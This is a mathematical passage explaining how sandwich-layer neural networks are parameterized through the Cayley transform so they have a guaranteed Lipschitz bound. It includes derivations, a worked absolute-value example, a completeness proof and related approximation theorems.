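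We still have to make $V_kV_k^\top + D_kD_k^\top$ diagonal. Its off-diagonal entries are the inner products between rows of the wide matrix $[\,V_k\;\;D_k\,]$, so these rows must be perpendicular to one another. Their squared lengths then appear on the diagonal. We can separate the lengths from the directions by writing

$$D_k = \sqrt2\,\Psi_kA_k, \qquad V_k = \sqrt2\,\Psi_kB_k, \qquad A_kA_k^\top + B_kB_k^\top = I,$$

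where $\Psi_k$ is a positive diagonal matrix. The last condition makes the rows of $[\,B_k\;\;A_k\,]$ orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular and have length 1. The diagonal block becomes

$$2\Psi_k\big(A_kA_k^\top + B_kB_k^\top\big)\Psi_k = 2\Psi_k^2,$$

so the multiplier is $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$. The main text of Wang and Manchester's paper prints $\Lambda_k = \tfrac12\Psi_k^2$, which does not fit the constants it gives for the first and last layers, while the paper's appendix uses $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$.

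The first and last diagonal blocks of $H$ are $\gamma I$. We get the first by setting $D_{-1} = \sqrt\gamma\,I$, and the last by setting $D_L = \sqrt\gamma A_L$ and $V_L = \sqrt\gamma B_L$, again with $A_LA_L^\top + B_LB_L^\top = I$.

### From free matrices to orthonormal columns

We now need to turn unconstrained parameters into matrices $A$ and $B$ with $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$. If we stack $A^\top$ on top of $B^\top$ and call the result $Q$, this condition becomes $Q^\top Q = I$, so the columns of $Q$ must be orthonormal.

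For square matrices, the Cayley transform turns a skew-symmetric matrix $K$, one with $K^\top = -K$, into the orthogonal matrix $(I-K)(I+K)^{-1}$. Such a $K$ is easy to produce, since $X - X^\top$ is skew-symmetric for any square $X$. In two dimensions, $K$ contains a single free number $t$, and the transform returns a rotation whose angle has cosine $(1-t^2)/(1+t^2)$. Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the square version to build orthogonal layers in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, and Wang and Manchester cite them as their source for the technique.

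In a sandwich layer $Q$ is taller than it is wide. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons, $A$ is $m \times m$ and $B$ is $m \times n$, so $Q$ has $m+n$ rows and $m$ columns. Jauch, Hoff and Dunson (2018), in *Random orthogonal matrices and the Cayley transform*, describe how to handle this case. They form a larger skew-symmetric matrix, apply the square transform and keep only the first columns, which are still orthonormal. With an $m \times m$ matrix $X$ and an $n \times m$ matrix $Y$, the larger matrix is

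$$K = \begin{bmatrix} X - X^\top & -Y^\top\\ Y & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

This seems to require inverting a matrix of size $m+n$, but a smaller inverse is enough. Since $(I-K)(I+K)^{-1} = 2(I+K)^{-1} - I$, we only need the first $m$ columns of $(I+K)^{-1}$. Call their upper and lower parts $S_1$ and $S_2$. The lower rows of the equation for the inverse give $YS_1 + S_2 = 0$, so $S_2 = -YS_1$. Substituting this into the upper rows gives $(I + X - X^\top + Y^\top Y)S_1 = I$. With

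$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y,$$

we have $S_1 = (I+Z)^{-1}$. The first $m$ columns of the transform are the matrix $Q$ that we need. Its upper $m$ rows give $A^\top$ and its lower $n$ rows give $B^\top$:

$$A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I+Z)^{-1}.$$

One of Wang and Manchester's networks for handwritten digits begins with a layer that has 784 inputs and 190 neurons. The layer's Cayley transform inverts a 190 × 190 matrix instead of a 974 × 974 one.

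### Proof that the formula always works

The inverse of $I+Z$ exists for all $X$ and $Y$. For any vector $v$, the skew-symmetric part contributes nothing to $v^\top Zv$, because $v^\top Xv$ and $v^\top X^\top v$ are the same number. This leaves

$$v^\top(I+Z)v = \|v\|^2 + \|Yv\|^2 \ge \|v\|^2.$$

If $(I+Z)v = 0$, then $\|v\|^2 \le 0$, so $v = 0$. Since $I+Z$ is square and sends only the zero vector to zero, it is invertible. The same inequality shows that $I+Z$ never shortens a vector, so its inverse has spectral norm at most 1, and the entries of the inverse stay between $-1$ and $1$ throughout training.

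For the orthonormal columns, call the output of the formula $Q$. The matrices $I-Z$ and $(I+Z)^{-1}$ commute, so multiplying $Q$ by $I+Z$ from the right removes the inverse from both blocks:

$$Q(I+Z) = \begin{bmatrix}I-Z\\-2Y\end{bmatrix}.$$

Now multiply each side by its own transpose. Because $Z + Z^\top = 2Y^\top Y$, we get

$$\begin{aligned}
(I+Z)^\top Q^\top Q\,(I+Z) &= (I-Z)^\top(I-Z) + 4Y^\top Y\\
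&= I - 2Y^\top Y + Z^\top Z + 4Y^\top Y\\
&= I + 2Y^\top Y + Z^\top Z\\
&= (I+Z)^\top(I+Z).
\end{aligned}$$

Since $I+Z$ is invertible, we can cancel it on both sides, which leaves $Q^\top Q = I$.

The smallest case has one input and one neuron. Then $X - X^\top = 0$, and a single number $y$ determines

$$A = \frac{1-y^2}{1+y^2}, \qquad B = \frac{-2y}{1+y^2}.$$

The point $(A, B)$ lies on the unit circle for every $y$. It is $(1, 0)$ at $y = 0$ and $(0, -1)$ at $y = 1$, and it approaches $(-1, 0)$ as $y$ grows but never reaches it.

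The map is also smooth, as gradient descent requires, because each entry of $(I+Z)^{-1}$ is a ratio of polynomials in the entries of $X$ and $Y$, and the denominator, $\det(I+Z)$, is never zero. Some other ways of producing orthonormal columns lack this property. For example, $M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$ is undefined when the columns of the tall matrix $M$ are linearly dependent.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but on a computer $Q^\top Q = I$ holds only up to rounding error. Trockman and Kolter found that their square Cayley layers stayed highly orthogonal in 32-bit precision, regardless of the number of channels.

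### Reading off the weights

We can now compare the blocks below the diagonal. In $H$ the block for a middle layer is $-\Lambda_kW_k$, and in $PP^\top$ it is $-V_kD_{k-1}^\top = -2\Psi_kB_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$. Dividing by $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$ gives the weight. In the first layer, $D_{-1} = \sqrt\gamma\,I$ takes the place of $\sqrt2\,\Psi_{k-1}A_{k-1}$. In the last layer, the block of $H$ is $-W_L$, with no multiplier to divide by. The weights are therefore

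$$\begin{aligned}
W_0 &= \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\Psi_0^{-1}B_0,\\
W_k &= 2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1} \qquad (1 \le k \le L-1),\\
W_L &= \sqrt{2\gamma}\,B_LA_{L-1}^\top\Psi_{L-1}.
\end{aligned}$$

For these weights and the multipliers $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$, the matrix $H$ equals $PP^\top$, so it is positive semidefinite and the network has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$. This holds for every choice of the free parameters. Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every network satisfying the LMI has weights of this form.

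The user fixes the bound $\gamma$ before training, and it appears only in the formulas for the first and last weights, $W_0$ and $W_L$. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 doubles both.

### The free parameters and how layers share them

Let $n_0$ be the number of inputs, $n_1, \dots, n_L$ the widths of the hidden layers and $n_{L+1}$ the number of outputs. An optimizer works with the following quantities.

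| Parameter | Shape | Index | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_k$ | $n_{k+1} \times n_{k+1}$ | $0 \le k \le L$ | Cayley transform, gives $A_k$ and $B_k$ |
| $Y_k$ | $n_k \times n_{k+1}$ | $0 \le k \le L$ | Cayley transform, gives $A_k$ and $B_k$ |
| $d_k$ | vector of length $n_{k+1}$ | $0 \le k \le L-1$ | $\Psi_k = \mathrm{diag}(e^{d_k})$ |
| $b_k$ | vector of length $n_{k+1}$ | $0 \le k \le L$ | bias |

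The exponential keeps the diagonal of $\Psi_k$ positive for every real $d_k$. The paper gives $d_j$ length $n_j$, but $\Psi_j$ needs one entry for each of the $n_{j+1}$ neurons that $W_j$ feeds. The biases are unconstrained because they do not appear in the LMI.

A hidden layer of width $n$ that follows another layer of width $n$ has $n^2$ weights, while $X_k$ and $Y_k$ together hold $2n^2$ free numbers. Part of this surplus has no effect, because only the skew-symmetric part of $X_k$, which has $n(n-1)/2$ independent entries, enters the formula. Jauch and colleagues show that the remaining numbers describe $Q$ without redundancy, since different choices of the skew-symmetric part and $Y$ always give a different $Q$.

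The weight $W_k$ depends on $B_k$ and $\Psi_k$, but also on $A_{k-1}$ and $\Psi_{k-1}$ from the layer before. The parameters $X_k$, $Y_k$ and $d_k$ therefore influence two weight matrices, the incoming weights $W_k$ and the outgoing weights $W_{k+1}$. This sharing is what lets the bound apply to the network as a whole. For any unit vector $v$ with one entry per neuron of the layer, the condition $A_kA_k^\top + B_kB_k^\top = I$ implies

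$$\|B_k^\top v\|^2 + \|A_k^\top v\|^2 = 1.$$

If the incoming weights depend strongly on a combination $v$ of neurons, then $\|B_k^\top v\|$ is close to 1 and $\|A_k^\top v\|$ is close to 0, so the outgoing weights must be nearly insensitive to $v$, after allowing for the scaling by $\Psi_k$. The last matrix, $A_L$, appears in no weight and only completes the block $\gamma I$ at the bottom of $H$.

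*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the diagonal block in the same way. It replaces the LMI for the whole network with one small inequality per layer, and links neighbouring layers through a matrix that equals $2\Psi_kA_kA_k^\top\Psi_k$ in the notation used here. Its multiplier is the square of the diagonal scaling matrix, which agrees with $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$. Its proof inverts the linking matrices, so it assumes that each $A_k$ is invertible, which held in all the paper's experiments. The factorization $H = PP^\top$ doesn't need this assumption, which the network for $|x|$ violates.

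### The absolute value, step by step

The network $|x| = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$, with ReLU as $\sigma$, has an LMI bound of 1, so the construction should be able to produce it with $\gamma = 1$. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Take

$$X_0 = 0,\quad Y_0 = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\end{bmatrix},\quad d_0 = 0,\quad X_1 = 0,\quad Y_1 = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},$$

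with all biases zero. Here $X_0$ is a $2 \times 2$ matrix and $X_1$ a single number. Since $d_0 = 0$, the scaling $\Psi_0$ is the identity.

For the hidden layer,

$$Z_0 = Y_0^\top Y_0 = \tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\\-1 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged and sends $(1,1)$ to zero. On the direction $(1,-1)$, the factor $(I+Z_0)^{-1}(I-Z_0)$ is therefore $0/2 = 0$, and on $(1,1)$ it is $1$. The row $Y_0$ points along $(1,-1)$, where $(I+Z_0)^{-1}$ is multiplication by $\tfrac12$, so $B_0^\top = -2Y_0(I+Z_0)^{-1} = -Y_0$. This gives

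$$A_0 = \tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\1 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad B_0 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the output layer, $Z_1 = Y_1^\top Y_1 = 1$. Hence $A_1 = (1-1)/(1+1) = 0$ and $B_1^\top = -2Y_1/2 = -Y_1$, which means $B_1 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$. The weights are

$$W_0 = \sqrt2\,B_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \sqrt2\,B_1A_0^\top = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\end{bmatrix}\cdot\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\1 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

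These are the weights of $|x|$. The factorization behind them is

$$P = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & \tfrac1{\sqrt2} & \tfrac1{\sqrt2} & 0\\ 1 & \tfrac1{\sqrt2} & \tfrac1{\sqrt2} & 0\\ 0 & -\tfrac1{\sqrt2} & -\tfrac1{\sqrt2} & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad PP^\top = \begin{bmatrix}1 & -1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & -1 & 1\end{bmatrix} = H.$$

The two zeros in the middle of $H$ are the off-diagonal entries of $2\Lambda_0$. They come from multiplying the second and third rows of $P$, which gives $-1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$.

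Changing the parameters one at a time shows how the bound survives. Suppose we multiply $Y_0$ by a number $c$. If the optimizer worked on the ordinary weights, multiplying $W_0$ by $c$ would turn the function into $c|x|$ for positive $c$, which breaks the bound as soon as $c$ exceeds 1. Here, the network becomes

$$\frac{2c}{1+c^2}\,|x|$$

for positive $c$. Its slope is 1 at $c = 1$ and smaller everywhere else. Doubling $Y_0$ gives $0.8|x|$, and multiplying it by ten gives about $0.2|x|$.

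If we restore $c = 1$ and flip the sign of one entry, so that $Y_0 = -\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$, the incoming weights become $W_0 = (1,1)^\top$. With the old outgoing weights $(1, 1)$, the network would compute $2\sigma(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. But $A_0$ changes along with $B_0$ and now sends $(1,1)$ to zero, so $W_1$ becomes $(0, 0)$ even though the output layer's own parameters, $X_1$ and $Y_1$, are unchanged.

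The vector $d_0$ shifts scale between a neuron's input and output weights. With the original $Y_0$ and $d_0 = (\ln 0.1,\, 0)$, we get $\Psi_0 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, $W_0 = (10, -1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (0.1, 1)$. This is the network $\tfrac1{10}\sigma(10x) + \sigma(-x)$ from the previous section, and $\Psi_0^2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$ is the multiplier that gave it an LMI bound of 1. Training a network of this form therefore searches jointly over the weights and a multiplier that proves the bound, without solving a semidefinite program.

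### Training with the free parameters

If $\mathcal M$ is the map from $\theta$ to the weights and biases, and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss, the task is

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathbb{R}^N}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\mathcal M(\theta)}\big).$$

This is an unconstrained, non-convex problem. Each training step computes $A_k$, $B_k$ and $\Psi_k$ from the current parameters, forms the weights, runs the network on a batch of data, and differentiates the loss with respect to $X$, $Y$, $d$ and $b$.

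Wang and Manchester's group implements this in RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, a Julia package. Its *Package Overview* distinguishes direct parameters, which the optimizer updates, from explicit parameters, which are the weights and biases. The direct parameters must be converted to explicit ones inside the loss function. If a user builds the network outside it, the differentiation software cannot track how the direct parameters affect the loss and returns zero gradients. The documentation describes the conversion as the computational bottleneck in training. For reinforcement learning, where a program may run a network many times between updates, it recommends computing the explicit parameters once and storing them.

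In their experiments, Wang and Manchester replaced $X$ by $gX/\|X\|_F$ and $Y$ by $hY/\|Y\|_F$, where $g$ and $h$ are trainable numbers and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They did this because $Z$ is linear in $X$ but quadratic in $Y$, so scaling $X$ changes $Z$ differently from scaling $Y$. Trockman and Kolter had found that a similar rescaling made learning easier. The guarantee still holds because the rescaled matrices are just another choice of $X$ and $Y$. The only new restriction is that the original $X$ and $Y$ must be nonzero.

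After training, the weights can replace the free parameters, leaving a standard feedforward network that runs at the usual speed. The matrices $\Psi_k^2$ serve as a certificate that anyone can check against the LMI.

### Other ways to satisfy such an inequality

Besides $PP^\top$, the matrix can be factored as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal and $D$ is block-diagonal. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) use this factorization in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. The matrix is positive definite exactly when every block of $D$ is. For a feedforward network, each block of $D$ depends on the inverse of the one before it, so the weights must be chosen layer by layer to keep the next block positive definite. Juston and colleagues developed this approach for residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. The addition puts extra blocks in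 the corners of the matrix, which breaks the tridiagonal pattern.

Juston and colleagues name the absence of square roots as an advantage over the Cholesky factorization that Wang and Manchester mention. The advantage is limited, because the Cayley construction never computes a Cholesky factor during training. It builds $P$ directly, and its most computationally demanding step is inverting $I+Z$. Requiring strictly positive definite blocks also excludes networks on the edge of the permitted set. They describe the excluded cases as having measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would almost never be one of them. The $|x|$ network with $\gamma = 1$ is excluded because its $H$ is singular, but networks arbitrarily close to it are still allowed.

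Cayley transforms are also used in other architectures. *LipSSM* (2026) uses a generalized version to bound the Lipschitz constant of state-space models, which process sequences by updating an internal state. Its construction needs a matrix $R$ with $2I - R^\top R \succeq 0$, which allows spectral norms up to $\sqrt2$. Its transform produces only matrices with norm at most 1, so the inequality always holds, but the construction never uses the permitted norms above 1. In the sandwich construction, $R$ corresponds to $\sqrt2A^\top$, whose norm can reach $\sqrt2$. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the sandwich construction unchanged, including the exponential for $\Psi$, in networks that help certify the stability of a controlled system.

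## Which networks can the parameterization reach?

Wang and Manchester prove in Theorem 3.1 that a feedforward network satisfies the LMI with bound $\gamma$ if and only if its weights have the form derived in the previous section, which for a middle layer is $W_k = 2\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$. They call such a parameterization complete because it reaches every network that satisfies the LMI. A parameterization can satisfy the LMI for every choice of its parameters without being complete. For example, a map that always returned zero weights would miss every network with nonzero weights. The factorization $H = PP^\top$ already gave the "if" half of the theorem. For the "only if" half, we start from weights that satisfy the LMI and recover parameters that produce them.

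### Recovering the parameters from the weights

Suppose we have weights $W_k$ and multipliers $\Lambda_k$ with $H \succeq 0$. Set $\Psi_k = \Lambda_k^{1/2}$, so that $d_k$ holds the logarithms of the diagonal of $\Psi_k$. Then solve the weight formulas for $B_k$, one layer at a time:

$$B_0 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\gamma}}\Psi_0W_0,\qquad B_k = \tfrac12\Psi_kW_k\Psi_{k-1}^{-1}A_{k-1}^{-\top},\qquad B_L = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\gamma}}W_L\Psi_{L-1}^{-1}A_{L-1}^{-\top}.$$

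After each $B_k$, choose a matrix $A_k$ with $A_kA_k^\top = I - B_kB_k^\top$, for example by a Cholesky factorization. Such an $A_k$ exists only if $I - B_kB_k^\top \succeq 0$, and the LMI guarantees this. The upper-left corner of $H$, made of the blocks $\gamma I$, $-\Lambda_0W_0$ and $2\Lambda_0$, is positive semidefinite because $H$ is. Its Schur complement is

$$2\Lambda_0 - \tfrac1\gamma\Lambda_0W_0W_0^\top\Lambda_0 = 2\Psi_0\big(I - B_0B_0^\top\big)\Psi_0 \succeq 0,$$

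so $A_0$ exists and the Schur complement equals $2\Psi_0A_0A_0^\top\Psi_0$. Eliminating the input from $H$ puts this matrix in place of $2\Lambda_0$ and leaves a smaller positive semidefinite matrix of the same block-tridiagonal shape. The new upper-left corner is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2\Psi_0A_0A_0^\top\Psi_0 & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1\\ -\Lambda_1W_1 & 2\Lambda_1\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

and its Schur complement is $2\Psi_1(I - B_1B_1^\top)\Psi_1$. The same argument then works for every later layer.

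The formula for $B_k$ contains the inverse of $A_{k-1}^\top$, which may not exist. In that case we use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that it does not send to zero, and the product $B_kA_{k-1}^\top$ still gives the correct weight. To see why, let $P$ be the upper-left block of a positive semidefinite matrix. If $v^\top Pv = 0$, the block below $P$ must also send $v$ to zero, since otherwise the quadratic form of the full matrix could become negative. Any combination of neurons that $A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$ sends to zero therefore has no effect through $W_k$ either.

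If $A_{k-1} = 0$, then $W_k = 0$, and Wang and Manchester reset $A_{k-1}$ to the identity in their proof. The reset is unnecessary because the pseudoinverse of zero is zero, so the general rule already gives $B_k = 0$ and the correct weight. The reset would also break the condition $A_{k-1}A_{k-1}^\top + B_{k-1}B_{k-1}^\top = I$.

The network $|x| = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ with $\gamma = 1$ and $\Lambda = I$ has a singular $A_0$. Here $B_0 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,-1)^\top$, and a Cholesky factorization gives

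$$I - B_0B_0^\top = \tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_0 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here the pseudoinverse of $A_0^\top$ equals $A_0$, so $B_1 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}A_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}$. The output weight is $\sqrt2\,B_1A_0^\top = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$, as required. In the previous section, the same network came from a different $A_0$, with every entry equal to $\tfrac12$, and $B_1 = \tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$. Many parameter vectors can therefore give the same weights.

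### The matrices that the Cayley transform misses

The last step is to find $X_k$ and $Y_k$ from $A_k$ and $B_k$. Inverting the Cayley formula gives

$$Z = (I - A^\top)(I + A^\top)^{-1},\qquad Y = -\tfrac12B^\top(I+Z),$$

and we can take $X$ to be the part of $\tfrac12(Z - Z^\top)$ below the diagonal. The formula for $Z$ requires $I + A^\top$ to be invertible, so it fails when $A$ has the eigenvalue $-1$. With one input and one neuron, this is the point $(A, B) = (-1, 0)$, which no finite $y$ reaches.

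Requiring that $-1$ not be an eigenvalue of $A_k$ excludes no networks, because $A_k$ is not unique. If $Q_k$ is orthogonal, $A_kQ_k$ satisfies the same condition as $A_k$. Replacing $A_k$ by $A_kQ_k$ changes $B_{k+1}$ to $B_{k+1}Q_k$, so the product $B_{k+1}A_k^\top$, on which the next weight depends, stays the same. Wang and Manchester choose $Q_k$ so that $-1$ is not an eigenvalue of $A_kQ_k$.

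We can always make $I + A$ invertible by flipping the signs of some columns of $A$. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix of signs. Since $(S + A)S = I + AS$, the matrix $I + AS$ is invertible exactly when $\det(S + A) \neq 0$. This determinant is a polynomial in the signs, with degree at most 1 in each sign, and the product of all the signs has coefficient 1. Such a polynomial cannot be zero for every choice of signs.

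### Every network with spectral norms of at most 1

The simplest way to build a network with Lipschitz bound 1 is to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1. The sandwich parameterization reaches all of these networks, as we can check by setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\Lambda_k = I$ in $H$. For one hidden layer,

$$H = \begin{bmatrix}I & -W_0^\top & 0\\ -W_0 & 2I & -W_1^\top\\ 0 & -W_1 & I\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}I & -W_0^\top & 0\\ -W_0 & I & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\ 0& I & -W_1^\top\\ 0 & -W_1 & I\end{bmatrix}.$$

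A deeper network gives one such term per weight matrix. Each hidden block $2I$ splits into two identities, one for the weights entering the layer and one for the weights leaving it. Every term is positive semidefinite when $\|W\| \le 1$, because

$$\|u\|^2 - 2w^\top Wu + \|w\|^2 \;\ge\; \|u\|^2 - 2\|w\|\|u\| + \|w\|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

By Theorem 3.1, the sandwich form with $\gamma = 1$ can represent every stack of orthogonal or spectrally normalised layers with slope-restricted activations, at the same widths and depth. For other values of $\gamma$, it can represent every network whose product bound is at most $\gamma$, because the LMI bound never exceeds the product bound.

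The converse fails. The network for $|x|$ satisfies the LMI with $\gamma = 1$, but both of its weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$.

### Linear layers

Wang and Manchester prove a similar result for a single linear layer. A sandwich layer gathers the factors on both sides of one activation:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\Psi^{-1}Bh_{\text{in}} + b\big).$$

If $\sigma$ is the identity, then $\Psi$ cancels and the layer multiplies its input by $2A^\top B$. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that the matrices of this form are exactly those with spectral norm at most 1.

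To see that the norm never exceeds 1, take unit vectors $u$ and $w$. The rows of $[\,A\;\;B\,]$ are orthonormal, so this matrix does not lengthen the vector that stacks $w$ on $u$, and $\|Aw + Bu\|^2 \le 2$. Hence

$$4\,(Aw)^\top(Bu) = \|Aw+Bu\|^2 - \|Aw-Bu\|^2 \le 2,$$

which means $w^\top(2A^\top B)u \le 1$.

For the other direction, take a matrix $W$ with $\|W\| \le 1$ and write its singular value decomposition as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and the singular values $s_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Let $A = \Sigma_aU^\top$ and $B = \Sigma_bV^\top$, where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ hold numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ on their diagonals. The problem then splits into one pair of equations for each singular value, $a_i^2 + b_i^2 = 1$ and $2a_ib_i = s_i$, which have the solution

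$$a_i = \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s_i} + \sqrt{1-s_i}\big),\qquad b_i = \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s_i} - \sqrt{1-s_i}\big).$$

A singular value of 1 gives $a_i = b_i = 1/\sqrt2$, a singular value of 0.6 gives about 0.949 and 0.316, and a singular value of 0 gives 1 and 0. The construction requires $s_i \le 1$, since otherwise the square root of $1 - s_i$ is not real. As before, multiplying $A$ and $B$ from the left by the same orthogonal matrix leaves $A^\top B$ unchanged and can remove any eigenvalue $-1$ from $A$.

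### Completeness is relative to the LMI

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can fail the LMI at $\gamma = 1$, in which case the sandwich form cannot represent it. For example, the network $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ computes $x$, but its LMI bound is 2. The network with three unit vectors at 120° also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its LMI bound is about 1.06.

The parameterization can exclude a set of weights and still reach the function those weights compute. For inputs between $-c$ and $c$, the network $\sigma(x + c) - c$ also equals $x$, because its one neuron is always on, and its LMI bound is 1. Scaling down an excluded network's output can also make the network reachable. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the LMI bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ (about 1.253) times the worst-case constant over all patterns of on and off neurons. If that constant is 1, multiplying the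 output by 0.79 is always enough.

Bounding only the true Lipschitz constant would be a much weaker restriction. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) considers networks with one hidden layer whose only constraint is that their true constant be at most $L$. On any bounded set, these networks can approximate every real-valued function with Lipschitz constant $L$ as closely as desired. The note describes this setting as an idealized version of training under a Lipschitz constraint. No practical method can enforce the constraint exactly in general, since computing the true constant is NP-hard.

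### What norm-bounded ReLU networks cannot approximate

For networks that we can build and train, the answer depends on the architecture. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are increasing scalar functions with Lipschitz constant 1. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. No layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation. A ReLU neuron that is off sets its component of the gradient to zero, so the gradient keeps its full length only if every neuron that receives a nonzero component is on. The function $|x|$ has slope $\pm1$ and is not linear, so these networks cannot represent it at any depth.

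Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort instead, an activation that sorts the entries of a vector within groups. It is called MaxMin when the groups have two entries and FullSort when it sorts the whole vector. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so the gradient keeps its length. Anil and colleagues compared the activations on cone-shaped functions with slope 1 in many dimensions. Each network had to separate two probability distributions as far as a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can, and the best possible score was 1.

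| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every real-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. For any two networks in the class, they constructed networks in the class that compute their maximum and minimum. This is enough for approximation if the class can also match any two values that the Lipschitz constant permits at any two points. The construction stacks the weight matrices of the two networks, which can raise the spectral norm above 1. They therefore limited the sum of absolute values in each row of the weight matrices after the first layer, and left open whether the result holds when the spectral norm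 is limited instead.

*Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) gives an approximation theorem for networks of what it calls SpectralDense layers, but the theorem allows the output to grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$ at the end. Accounting for this growth can reduce a certified radius by up to the same factor.

### Residual networks

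ReLU is more powerful in residual networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) studies layers of the form $x - \tau W^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$ with $\|W\| \le 1$ and $0 \le \tau \le 2$, which have Lipschitz constant at most 1. It proves that networks of these layers can approximate every real-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. Such a layer can replace two entries with their maximum and minimum, and every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear pieces.

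Brau and colleagues take this as evidence that the residual term is sufficient for expressivity, but the theorem does not fully support this for networks used in practice. It allows the first matrix, which maps the input into the hidden layers, to have any norm, and excludes any network whose overall Lipschitz constant exceeds 1. Existing implementations fix that matrix's norm at 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not cover this case.

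The second theorem uses constraints that a program can enforce, and needs a width of only $d + 3$ for $d$ inputs. The network keeps a copy of the input in $d$ entries, computes the linear pieces one at a time, and tracks the running minimum and maximum in the other three. This requires constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and these maps are not 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

Both theorems concern functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one score per class. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can come arbitrarily close to any function with Lipschitz constant 1, but the approximating networks may have a larger constant.

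### Sandwich networks

No published approximation theorem for sandwich networks appears to exist. Neither Wang and Manchester nor Brau and colleagues, who discuss approximation, give one. For ReLU, however, a short calculation links the problem to MaxMin.

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can write the sandwich layer as $2A^\top\sigma(Bh + c)$, where the new bias $c$ includes $\Psi$. If the layer has $m$ neurons, the matrix $[\,-A\;\;B\,]$ has $m$ orthonormal rows, and we can add rows below them to make an orthogonal matrix $R$. We put $m$ zeros in front of $h$ and multiply by $R$, which makes the first $m$ entries equal to $v = Bh$. We then replace these entries with $-|v + c| - c$, which equals $v - 2\sigma(v + c)$, and leave the others unchanged. After we multiply by $R^\top$, the first $m$ entries are the layer's output. Every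 ReLU sandwich network is therefore a network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations take the absolute value of some entries and leave the rest unchanged. Anil and colleagues show that the absolute value and MaxMin are equally expressive under this norm constraint.

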